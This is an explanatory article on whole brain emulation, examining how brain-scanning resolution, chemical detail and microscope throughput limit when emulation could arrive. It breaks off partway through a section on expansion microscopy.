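# Brain scanning as a limit on when whole brain emulation arrives and how many people can be emulated

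## What is whole brain emulation, and what part does scanning play in it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, then build and run a computer model that would behave essentially as the original brain did. Science fiction writers usually call this uploading. Nobody has done it for a human or any other mammal. Later technical work takes much of its vocabulary from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that the Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom wrote after a workshop in 2007. They conceded that the technology was only theoretical, but they thought its goal was unusually well defined and might be reached by extrapolating from existing methods.

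The scan is the only step that uses the original brain, so it has to capture everything that makes the emulation a copy of that particular brain. The scanning methods closest to working destroy the brain as they go, so researchers can only guess at whatever the scan missed.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A brain works largely through neurons, cells that collect signals from other cells and send out an electrical pulse when they receive enough input. The signal crosses to the next neuron at a synapse, a junction where the sending cell usually releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the receiving cell. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

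A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a mouse brain about 70 million, a fruit fly's about 140,000 and the roundworm *C. elegans* about 300 in its whole nervous system, according to the round figures in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The human figure is uncertain. It comes from four male brains, and a second group that counted five female brains got an average of 67 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, concludes that the data support no range narrower than 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty is small compared with the difference between mouse and human, which is a factor of about 1,200. The fly's count is much firmer because researchers traced the cells one by one. The FlyWire map of an adult female's brain contains 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

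Finished connectomes exist only at the small end of this range. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that by September 2025 researchers had completed connectomes of the worm and the fruit fly. They had also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish but were still correcting the tracing. Their mouse and human samples were about one cubic millimetre each, and in the human sample they had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* described a male fruit fly's nervous system as the largest brain map to date.

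### Emulation and simulation

A simulation reproduces what a system does, and an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom formalize this distinction. Suppose a rule f updates a brain's state x(t) given the input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain's output is a function of its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with state X and rule F simulates the brain if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

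No program could strictly meet this standard for a brain. Brains are very probably chaotic, so even the smallest error in the starting state would grow until the program's states no longer matched the brain's. But brains are also noisy, and a person remains recognisably the same person despite the noise. The roadmap's softer standard therefore requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the program would behave in a way the original brain might have.

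Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diarist never wrote down, it would most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would either have the memory trace or report that there was none.

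Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that to emulate a brain, builders need a complete database of its parts and the rules by which neurons and synapses respond to input and change over time. They would not need to know why a patch of cortex is organised as it is, or how intelligence comes out of it. The hypothesis assumes scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail the builders can replace everything finer with a summary and lose nothing that affects behaviour. If no such level exists above the atoms, the project is probably hopeless. Otherwise, the level determines how detailed the scan must be.

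### The three capabilities

The 2008 roadmap divides the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation.

Scanning includes preparing the brain, handling the pieces and imaging the entire volume in a reasonable time. The images must be sharp enough to reconstruct the tissue and must also show the properties that determine how it functions, which may not be clear from its shape alone. Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, traces the cells, identifies their types and synapses, and estimates the parameters that govern their behaviour. This stage also includes developing mathematical models of neurons. Simulation needs memory, processing power and fast links between processors, along with a simulated body and an environment for it to perceive.

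Zanichelli and colleagues divide the field differently, into recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and "emulation and embodiment". They treat recording from living brains as a separate capability because a wiring map doesn't show how fast each neuron fires or how strongly a given synapse acts. Because they expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, they propose learning how function follows from structure in worms, fish and flies, where researchers may be able to measure both, and then applying the results to bigger brains. If a person's brain were scanned after death and no such recordings had been made in life, researchers would have to infer its function entirely from its structure.

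### One brain on the destructive route

Sandberg and Bostrom built their roadmap around destructive scanning, in which imaging a dead, chemically fixed brain destroys the tissue. They judged that scanning a living brain without damaging it would be much harder, whereas slicing already worked on small samples. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) have since used slicing to map the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, and *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* describes what each step involves.

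The team first fixed the tissue, which locks its structure in place, and stained it so that cell membranes would show up under an electron beam. They prepared many specimens, checked them for damage, examined 44 closely with X-rays and kept the best one. Emulating a particular person wouldn't allow this kind of selection, because that person has only one brain.

Next they cut the specimen into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. Seven electron microscopes imaged the slabs over 13 months. In each microscope, an ion beam shaved about 8 nanometres off a slab, the microscope imaged the newly exposed surface, and the cycle repeated until the slab was gone. The final image contained 160 trillion voxels (the smallest volume elements of a three-dimensional image) and covered a block of 0.082 cubic millimetres, about a third of which was not tissue.

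Expansion microscopy is the main alternative at this stage. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel and swell it, now by up to twenty times. An ordinary light microscope cannot resolve anything much below 200 nanometres, as Schons explains, but it can pick out synapses in swollen tissue. Researchers can also mark particular proteins with fluorescent dyes, which adds chemical information that is mostly missing from the grey images electron microscopes produce.

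The next step is tracing the neurons. For the fly, software divided the images into neurons and located 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites. About four in five of its detections were correct, and it found about four in five of the actual sites. Twenty-nine people then spent three years correcting the neurons, which Berg and colleagues estimate took 44 person-years of work. The result contains 166,691 neurons and is a finished connectome by the standards of the field, but only 40.1% of its synaptic connections run between two traced neurons. The others have at least one end on a stray fragment. The dataset still contains 84.6 million of these fragments, most of them tiny. It is not yet known whether an emulation could tolerate gaps on that scale.

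Turning a traced map into a working model requires parameters for each neuron and synapse, such as how strong a connection is or how quickly a cell recovers after firing. Schons estimates that even a simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 parameters. Some can come from the images. The fly team, for example, trained a classifier to predict from a synapse's appearance which chemical it releases. Others come from recordings of living animals, or from assumption. In 2024, a Berkeley group relied heavily on assumption when they gave the neurons in the female fly's map very simple rules and fed simulated sugar signals into its taste cells. The resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to get these results, and the model did not reproduce learning,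 flight or courtship.

In the last step, a computer runs the model, updating every neuron from moment to moment while a simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements. An emulation could hardly go long without a body, since people deprived of sensation develop mental deficits within days.

People can reach this step without having done the earlier ones properly. Leong (2026) reported in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that within days of the male fly map's release in September 2026, a software engineer had connected a simulation of it to the video game Doom, choosing for himself how the neurons' activity would work the controls. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. They had estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which is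 far too coarse to show a single cell, so the simulation did not reproduce anyone's connectome.

### A typical human or a particular one

So what would count as success? Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of levels.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
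| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list joined, so that each object in the brain has its counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills intact |
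| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, for example to do a normal human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

They do not count anything below level 3 as emulation, and they leave the sixth level mostly to philosophers. For scanning, the important gap lies between levels 4 and 5. Researchers who want to emulate a typical human could pool partial scans from many brains, recordings from other people and animals, and general statistics about how cell types connect. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because no single individual will supply enough data. Level 5 requires one person's own wiring, because that person's memories and habits presumably lie in the details that differ from everyone else's. The Brighter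 Side of News reported in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* that researchers led by Ruohan Zhang at Warwick similarly distinguish a large brain simulation from a "digital twin" of one person. They consider measurement, more than computing power, the main obstacle to the twin. Their twin has to keep up with a living brain as it changes, which is harder than emulating a brain preserved at one moment.

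"The first human emulation" could therefore mean either the first generic emulation or the first copy of a particular person, and the two could arrive decades apart. A generic emulation that could do a job might transform the economy without being a copy of anyone in particular.

A template is a scanned individual whose emulation can be copied, and a copy is one running instance of an emulation. Software is easy to duplicate, so a single template could in principle yield millions of copies. They would start with the same memories and then drift apart as their experiences differed. Scanning is a one-time cost for each template, while every copy adds computing costs.

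### The last technology to arrive

An emulation needs all three capabilities together, so it cannot arrive before the slowest of them is good enough:

arrival date = the latest of (scanning ready, interpretation ready, simulation ready)

The capability with the latest date is the bottleneck. Suppose computers are good enough in 2040, interpretation in 2050 and scanning in 2060. Emulation would then arrive in 2060, and faster computers would not bring it forward. Having scanning ready five years sooner would bring emulation forward by five years, but having it ready fifteen years sooner would bring emulation forward by only ten, because interpretation would then be the bottleneck. Sandberg later built a numerical model around such dates.

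The rule simplifies in two ways. First, the technologies affect each other. Better microscopes encourage better image processing and vice versa, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn that a technology that lags can also slow the others by reducing demand and funding for them. Second, whether a technology is "good enough" depends on the budget. A scanning method that works but is slow becomes fast when somebody buys a thousand machines.

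If scanning is the bottleneck, the arrival date of whole brain emulation depends on how quickly scanning improves. Forecasts based only on computing power would then be too early.

How suddenly human emulation arrives depends on which capability matures last. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it unlikely that scanning, interpretation and computing power would all mature together. If computing power comes last, people should see emulations of steadily larger animals first and have time to prepare. If scanning resolution or interpretation comes last, ample computing power may already be available, and the step from simple animals to humans could be short. If the scanning method works and only throughput is lacking, the pace depends on how much money governments or companies spend.

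Scanning may stay slow and expensive after the first success, while computing is cheap. There could then be a great many emulations copied from very few people.

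## How detailed must a brain scan be?

Researchers don't yet know what a brain scan must record for an emulation to work, which Zanichelli and colleagues call a central unresolved question. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or the scan might also need to capture particular proteins, the glial cells that surround the neurons, or even the shapes of individual molecules. The provisional answer from 2008 was a scan that shows every synapse and the thinnest nerve fibres. That answer still indicates how large the task is, but it leaves open how much chemistry the scan must also record.

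### Where the detail can stop

A scan that leaves out atomic detail can suffice only if the brain has scale separation, which means that a summary can replace the detail below some size. Sandberg and Bostrom give two examples of systems that have it. A laser's light comes from atoms interacting with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but an accurate model needs only the growth and decay of a few large-scale patterns in the light. A computer's logic operations don't depend on the details of its electric currents, so an emulator can track bits and ignore electrons. Turbulence lacks scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small scale too.

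Brains may resemble turbulence, because a tiny disturbance can sometimes change behaviour. For example, experimenters have influenced sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron. But this result mainly counts against models that lump many neurons together. It doesn't show whether a summary could replace the chemistry inside each neuron.

The most likely cut-off may be at the synapse, where a simple rule for how the synapse passes on signals and changes its strength would replace the chemistry. Another candidate lies between single molecules and concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a cut-off at the level of minicolumns, groups of about 100 interconnected neurons in the cortex, was less likely. They proposed settling the question by emulating small pieces of nervous system at several levels of detail and seeing which versions behave like the original. If a version does, the detail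 it left out was not needed, at least for that piece.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" uses a scale of eleven levels of increasing detail, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop that led to the paper. The first three levels describe the brain as information processing, whole regions or average activity, and the last two go down to single molecules and quantum effects. Researchers disagree about which of the levels in between, 4 to 9, an emulation would need.

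| Level | Name | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Which neurons connect, when each one fires, and the changing state of each synapse |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | As above, plus ion channels, voltages, currents and ion concentrations across each neuron's membrane |
| 6 | Metabolome | As above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
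| 7 | Proteome | As above, plus protein concentrations and gene activity |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | As above, plus how proteins have joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | As above, plus where the complexes sit inside the cell |

At level 4 a neuron can be modeled as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. At level 5 the model divides the neuron into compartments and treats each as a small electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, and the ion channels, which are pores that let charged atoms through, act as variable resistors. The compartments matter because a neuron's input branches do some computing of their own, which a single point cannot fully reproduce.

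The focus on levels 4 to 6 came from an informal poll at the workshop, in which most attendees placed the requirement in that range. Two thought that coarser models might be enough, and two thought that emulators might need elements of levels 8 or 9, at least at first. Fiala argued that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what distinguishes one brain from another, but that fully accounting for the effects of ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and random synaptic transmission would probably require level 6 or deeper. Others put the minimum for individual properties at level 5. The roadmap acknowledges only thirteen participants by name, so the poll reflected the opinions of a small group, and it was not based on any experiment.

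The first emulation may also need more detail than later ones, because its builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

### From a thin fibre to a voxel count

The same workshop agreed that emulation at levels 4 to 6 would need a scanning resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres. The first two numbers are based on the width of the thinnest neural structures. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals away, are about 50 nanometres across or less. The necks of synaptic spines, the small stalks on which many synapses sit, are similarly thin. At 5 nanometres per pixel, about ten pixels span a 50-nanometre fibre, enough to show its outline and separate it from its neighbours.

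The third number, the thickness of a slice, seems to reflect what the cutting machines of 2008 could do as much as what anatomy requires. A 50-nanometre fibre that runs parallel to the cut might appear in only one or two slices, so it is easy to lose. The male fly scan used much thinner layers of 8 nanometres, and flies have some of the finest nerve fibres known.

The number of voxels follows from the volume of the brain:

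voxel volume = 5 × 5 × 50 = 1,250 nm³ = 1.25 × 10⁻²⁴ m³

number of voxels = brain volume ÷ voxel volume

Sandberg and Bostrom give two different counts for the number of 5×5×50-nanometre voxels in a brain. Their discussion of microscopes gives 1.1 × 10²¹, but two pages later they give 1.4 × 10²¹. The lower count matches a brain of 1.4 litres, the volume they assume when they divide the brain into a grid for another purpose. Dividing that volume by the voxel volume gives 1.12 × 10²¹. The higher count would require either a brain of 1.75 litres, which is implausibly large for a typical person, or a 1.4-litre brain with voxels of 1,000 cubic nanometres. Voxels would be that size if the slices were 40 nanometres thick, the thickness they list for one of the slicing machines. They don't state their assumptions, so the higher count may simply be a slip.

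Recent work often uses figures of 10 to 20 nanometres. As the table shows, these change the count only slightly, even though they sound much easier to achieve.

| Brain volume | Voxel | Voxel volume | Number of voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 litres | 5×5×50 nm | 1,250 nm³ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 1.4 litres | 5×5×40 nm | 1,000 nm³ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 1.2 litres | 5×5×50 nm | 1,250 nm³ | 9.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.2 litres | 10×10×10 nm | 1,000 nm³ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
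| 1.2 litres | as in LICONN, a recent light-microscope method | about 2,100 nm³ | about 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

A 10-nanometre cube is wider than the 2008 voxel but only a fifth as deep, so its volume is smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain at 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). That is consistent with a brain of 1 to 1.4 litres at two bytes per voxel, the rate they use for the mouse.

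The 20-nanometre figure comes from LICONN, a form of expansion microscopy. Its developers swelled mouse cortex about sixteenfold and could then distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 nanometres apart in depth. They traced the neurons densely in about a million cubic micrometres of tissue. Voxels have to be smaller than the resolution, which is the smallest separation at which two objects still look distinct. Using 20×20×50 nanometres as the voxel size would therefore give too low a count for a 1.2-litre brain, only 6 × 10¹⁹ voxels. The LICONN dataset contains 0.47 trillion voxels, or one for roughly every 2,100 cubic nanometres of original tissue. At that density a human brain would need a little over half as many voxels as the 2008 requirement implies.

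Zanichelli and colleagues judge 250 nanometres, the sideways resolution of a much faster expansion microscope called ExA-SPIM, far too coarse for dense tracing. They think a planned version with a resolution of 50 to 150 nanometres may be nearly good enough. X-ray microscopes have resolved individual synapses at just under 40 nanometres, but detecting a synapse is easier than following both of its fibres back to their cell bodies. At Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Logan Collins proposed X-ray imaging of swollen tissue with voxels equivalent to 75 nanometres in the original brain. Even according to the favourable summary of his talk, tracing may need better resolution.

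Labelling neurons could reduce the detail a scan needs. The research organisation E11 Bio has used viruses to make mouse neurons produce random combinations of 18 distinctive proteins, so that each neuron carries something like a barcode. Software could then match fragments of the same neuron across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, and automatic tracing was eight times as accurate as with a single colour. The tissue had to be expanded only fivefold. But neurons must be alive to make the proteins, so a person whose brain was to be scanned this way would need the gene treatment before death.

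Scanners could also save effort by imaging some parts of the brain more coarsely. Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that only a tenth of the brain might need full resolution, since coarser images would do for the interiors of cell bodies and for white matter, the long-distance cabling. That would bring the count down to about 1.1 × 10²⁰. But it requires slices that survive imaging, so that operators can scan them coarsely first and return to the parts that matter. Methods that destroy each layer as they go, such as the ion beam that the fly team used, have to image everything finely. The scan might also have to include the spinal cord, which learns too, because without it an emulation could need months of something like rehabilitation. The cord weighs only 2.5% as much as the brain, so including it would hardly change the total.

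### What shape leaves out

Even a perfect outline of every fibre and synapse would leave out most of the chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that electron microscope images contain very little information about which transmitter a synapse releases, which receptors it binds to, or which ion channels a membrane contains. These molecules determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires.

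Software can infer some of this from structure. In the cortex, synapses with a prominent thickening on the receiving side are mostly excitatory, and those with a slight thickening appear to be inhibitory, though there are exceptions. The vesicles, which store the synapse's transmitter, also give clues. Small clear ones seem to hold the common fast transmitters. Larger ones with a dense core hold substances such as dopamine and serotonin, and the largest hold short protein chains called neuropeptides. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, vesicle shape does not narrow the identification any further. The fly team successfully predicted transmitters from images, which suggests that trained software can find cues that human observers missed, at least in flies.

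The strength of a synapse is harder to determine from a scan. A synapse that has undergone lasting strengthening probably changes in size and curvature, so its shape should partly reflect what the animal has learned. But many synapses are "silent", meaning they lack AMPA receptors, the proteins they need to respond normally, until stimulation switches them on. In electron micrographs, silent synapses look the same as active ones. This is good evidence that shape alone is not enough, because a model that treated a silent synapse as active would have a connection where the brain effectively had none. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a scan might need to detect at least AMPA receptors.

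The evidence is mixed on whether a whole neuron's shape predicts how it works. Some studies of one large type of cortical neuron found that shape predicted firing pattern, but another did not. Neurons with different shapes probably work differently, but neurons with the same shape may also differ in how they work. Model-fitting experiments found that several different mixtures of ion channels can produce the same activity, so a scan might not have to measure every channel. But the mixtures that work are isolated from one another, so builders would still have to set the channel values quite precisely.

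I think the underlying crux is which properties vary from cell to cell and which simply follow from a cell's type.

Experience sets synaptic strengths, so a scan of a particular person would have to capture the strength of each of at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Ion channels may be more predictable. Different types of neuron show distinctive patterns of gene activity, and the activity of some ion-channel genes correlates strongly with measured electrical currents. If a neuron's type determines most of its electrical behaviour, a scan only has to show enough detail to identify the type, and builders can get the rest from experiments on other brains. Estimates of the number of types range from about thirty, counting only those with names, to as many as 10,000, so compiling the data for every type could be a large project.

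A wiring map does not show the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond and often diffuse through the tissue instead of crossing one synapse. Simulations suggest that a single release of dopamine is detectable up to 20 micrometres away, a range that includes a great many synapses. The map does, however, show the spaces through which these chemicals diffuse.

At the Foresight Institute workshop, Barry Bentley used recordings of the worm *C. elegans* to argue that signals outside synapses matter more than most people assume. Only about 1% of the pairs of neurons with correlated activity had a synapse between them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two neurons can also fire together when a third drives both or when a chain of synapses links them. Bentley also found that most neurotransmitter receptors in the worm are on cells that receive no synapse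 from the cells producing the transmitter, which is harder to explain without signals outside synapses.

Renaud Jolivet made a similar case there for glial cells, which he put at 80% of the cells in the cortex. An electron microscope images glia along with everything else, so they don't obviously require a sharper scan, but we lack a good model of what they compute. If their fine details turn out to matter, Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation's storage needs to grow at least tenfold.

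Molecular labels are the most direct way to add chemical information to a scan. Researchers attach a fluorescent dye to an antibody that binds to one protein, image the tissue, wash the antibody out and repeat with another. In expanded mouse brain, one group has imaged more than 20 proteins in the same specimen and aligned the rounds to within 25 to 39 nanometres, close enough to assign most signals to the right synapse or its near neighbours. An older method, array tomography, does the same on ultrathin slices, then stains the same slices with metal and images them with an electron microscope. David Dalrymple told the Foresight Institute workshop that he didn't expect electron microscopy with membrane stains to work for uploading. He preferred expansion microscopy with antibodies for synaptic receptors, but said that making the neurons themselves visible was a challenge.

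It is unclear whether twenty proteins would be enough. One database lists about 3,000 proteins related to human synapses, though many probably play no part in signalling. Around 200 kinds of molecule help change a synapse's strength, and many of these may be redundant. A short, well-chosen list could therefore capture much of what matters, but nobody has shown which proteins belong on it.

Finding out how detailed a scan must be requires measuring both structure and function in the same brain. The largest such dataset in a mammal comes from the MICrONS consortium, which recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse and then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same brain with electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function directly from structure as a still unsolved problem.

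A scan of a dead brain also misses the brain's activity, so thoughts held only in that activity would be lost, and the emulation would probably have amnesia for the period just before the scan. This looks tolerable, because people have remained themselves after comas and after near-drowning in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity. Long-term memory and personality must therefore survive in the structure and chemistry of the tissue.

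### Why not scan a living brain?

A harmless scan would avoid many of these problems, since researchers could record brain function directly and try again if the scan failed. But no existing scanner comes close to the necessary detail, and the obstacles are mostly physical.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can image through a whole head. It detects signals from hydrogen atoms, chiefly in water, and a smaller voxel contains fewer of them. Halving a voxel's width therefore cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of eight, and going from 7.7 micrometres to 50 nanometres would cut it by a factor of more than three million. Stronger fields or longer exposures can compensate, but a living brain moves during the scan. In cats, the pulse moves brain tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres and breathing moves it by 300 to 950 micrometres, with still periods as short as 5 to 20 milliseconds.

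Water molecules move during an MRI scan, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite a calculation that this blurs any detail finer than 7.7 micrometres. They also cite an experiment that reached about 3.5 micrometres with tiny coils and very strong field gradients, so the limit is not absolute, but the image took 30 hours. At the synapse density of the MICrONS sample, a cube 7.7 micrometres wide would hold about 240 synapses. Ordinary brain scans are much coarser, and Zanichelli and colleagues mostly leave functional MRI out of their 2025 review because it cannot resolve individual neurons. Freezing a dead brain stops movement and water diffusion, but it also weakens the signal.

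Light microscopes can resolve cells in living animals, but brain tissue scatters light, which limits cellular imaging to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. An intact human brain is about 150 millimetres wide. Agents that make living tissue more transparent may help, but Zanichelli and colleagues still consider cellular imaging of a whole mouse brain physically infeasible. Even near the surface, an ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish the thinnest fibres, and swelling the tissue in a gel to separate them is impractical in a living patient.

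X-rays penetrate further and can resolve finer detail, but the radiation damages tissue. Muscle fibres lose their ability to contract above about 400,000 photons per square micrometre, and yeast cells die or leak above a million. X-ray microscopes that resolve 50 nanometres use more than that. Frozen tissue can take about a thousand times the dose without structural change, so X-rays remain a serious option for scanning dead brains. The group that resolved synapses at a resolution finer than 40 nanometres worked at very low temperatures with tissue embedded in radiation-resistant resin.

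The remaining proposals would put the instruments inside the brain. In one, about 10¹² nanomachines, roughly a dozen per neuron, would settle in or on the neurons and record their activity, and a computer would work out the connections from correlations in that activity. Robert Freitas, who studies medical nanotechnology, sketched a fibre network that could carry 10¹⁸ bits per second out of the body. Its fibres would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41% of the volume of blood in the brain, and might obstruct blood flow if they ran inside the vessels. Activity alone also might not reveal the wiring, let alone memories that weren't in use during the recording. Machines that could probe inside cells and physically trace the nerve fibres would avoid this problem, but they are further from existing technology.

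Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that too little was known about how such machines would interact with cells to say whether the idea was feasible. Its status has changed little since. The closest proposal under discussion is "neural dust", tiny implants that would communicate by ultrasound. Zanichelli and colleagues mention it only as a speculative exception to their claim that no foreseeable technology could record every neuron in a mouse at once, and Dalrymple listed it among the approaches he thought would not work. Replacing the brain piece by piece with artificial parts would be harder still, because each device would have to both scan living tissue and take over its function at the same time.

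### Was the resolution already good enough in 2008?

Sandberg and Bostrom claimed that if emulation needs no more detail than level 5, microscopes already had the required resolution. The remaining work would be handling the tissue and data and scaling the methods up to large brains.

For wiring, the claim has held up well. By 2008 one machine could shave tissue with an ion beam in layers of 30 to 50 nanometres and image each layer at a resolution of 5 nanometres or better. Another collected slices about 40 nanometres thick on tape for imaging at similar resolution. Both met the 5×5×50 standard. Since then, the fly maps and the mouse and human samples have all come from electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues credit this progress to faster imaging and better software, not to any large gain in resolution.

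Applying this to a whole human brain is difficult because long axons have to remain traceable across every cut, and cutting a brain into blocks damages the edges. One slicing microscope of the time damaged strips up to 5 micrometres wide, a hundred times the width of the thinnest fibres. Axons can therefore be lost at the boundaries between blocks, even if the microscope has ample resolution everywhere it images.

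The claim is much weaker for the rest of level 5. The roadmap defines that level to include the types and states of ion channels, which electron microscopes in 2008 did not show. Level 5 was therefore achievable only if software could infer the channels from shape, and Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating such parameters the hardest and least understood issue in interpreting a scan. The claim fits level 4 better, although silent synapses are a problem there too.

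If emulation needs level 6 or deeper, scanners would have to map proteins, their chemical states, small molecules or RNA throughout the brain, and sharper images of membranes wouldn't help much. Researchers can now label about 20 protein types in one specimen. Most estimates put the number of human protein types around 100,000, and the roadmap's upper limit for those directly involved in neural signalling is about 35,000. Imaging 20 labels at LICONN's voxel size would produce about 10²² values for a human brain, although some labels could probably be imaged more coarsely. At level 8, there might be so many possible protein states that it would be easier to store data on individual molecules.

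Deeper levels of detail would also require better preservation of the brain, since calcium levels and drifting neuromodulators may be lost before imaging begins. Losing them would erase only a little recent memory if they record just the last moments of activity. But if the emulation needs them for anything lasting, no microscope can recover them from the fixed tissue.

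## How long would it take to scan a human brain with present methods?

With the fastest methods yet used on brain tissue at this level of detail, one microscope running continuously would need roughly a million years to scan a human brain. Microscopes can share the work, so a million of them could in principle finish the imaging in a year. Untested combinations of existing techniques might cut the time for one microscope to between 15,000 and 70,000 years.

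All of these estimates use the same sum:

microscope-years = number of voxels ÷ voxels recorded per microscope per year

The number of voxels depends on how much detail the scan needs. The rate is harder to estimate, because a microscope's top speed leaves out time spent moving the sample, imaging overlaps or standing idle. It's safer to divide the number of voxels in a finished dataset by the total imaging time. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) gives the figures needed to do this for several instruments, and assumes a human brain of 1.2 litres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

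### Electron microscopes

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam across the tissue and records one point at a time. This is slow because the beam has to stay on each point long enough to produce a clear signal. Multi-beam microscopes scan many neighbouring patches at once. A team led by Shapson-Coe used one with 61 beams to image a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 326 days. Their voxels measured 4×4×33 nanometres, so the sample contained about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ of them and the microscope averaged 67 million per second. At that rate, one such microscope would take 1.05 million years to image a whole human brain.

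A transmission electron microscope sends a broad beam through a slice of tissue to a detector, which captures a whole tile of the image at once. Moving the slice from tile to tile takes up much of the time. A team led by Yin automated six of these microscopes and imaged a cubic millimetre in six months. Each microscope averaged about 16 million voxels per second. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take 3.6 million microscope-years.

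A team led by Zheng later built four microscopes that steer the beam across nine tiles before the slice has to move, which eliminates eight of every nine movements. They projected that the four could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days if each ran 65% of the time. From this work, Collins and colleagues estimate 333,333 microscope-years for a human brain, the lowest figure in their comparison of electron microscopes, but they seem to assume that the microscopes never stop. At 65% running time, four microscopes for 37 days is 148 microscope-days per cubic millimetre, or about 490,000 microscope-years for a 1.2-litre brain.

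The ion-beam method behind the male fly map is much slower. Over the 13 months of imaging, each of the seven microscopes recorded only about 0.7 million voxels per second. A human brain would take about 110 million microscope-years at that rate. In return, the fly team got much thinner layers and didn't have to handle any ultrathin slices. A newer version mills the surface with a broad beam of gas clusters, which can cover wider areas evenly, but I don't expect it to close a gap of more than a hundredfold by itself.

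Scanning a human brain with electron microscopy would take about 190,000 microscope-years, according to an informal online estimate from 2026. The estimate starts from 20 instruments scanning a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain in four years, and multiplies the resulting 80 microscope-years by 2,400, because a human brain is that many times larger. The mouse scan is a projection, although the estimate treats it as completed. Collins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mouse connectomes "could soon come within reach", and in September 2026 The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* still described mice as a future target.

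The projected speed of 500 cubic millimetres in 80 microscope-years requires each microscope to image about 200 million 10-nanometre cubes per second, which Zheng's microscopes should manage while they are running. The estimate is lower than 333,333 mainly because a 10-nanometre cube has 1.7 times the volume of the voxels that Zheng's team used. With the same cubes and microscopes running 65% of the time, the total would be about 280,000.

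The fast microscopes image slices 33 to 45 nanometres thick, so they don't normally record separate layers 10 nanometres deep. Recording those layers would require milling between images, and the microscopes would have to average 200 million voxels per second with the milling time included. I therefore consider 190,000 years optimistic for present equipment, though not by much compared with the other uncertainties.

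### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy uses ordinary light instead of an electron beam. The best evidence that it can work for connectomics is *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the LICONN method.

They first pumped a fixative and one ingredient of a gel through a mouse's blood vessels. After slicing the brain, they treated its proteins to make them bind to the gel, then formed the gel throughout the tissue. Heat and detergent loosened the tissue so that it could stretch. In water, the gel swelled about fourfold in each direction. A second gel held it at that size while a third formed inside it, and the third gel then swelled it again. The total expansion averaged 15.4 times. A dye that sticks to proteins made the cells visible.

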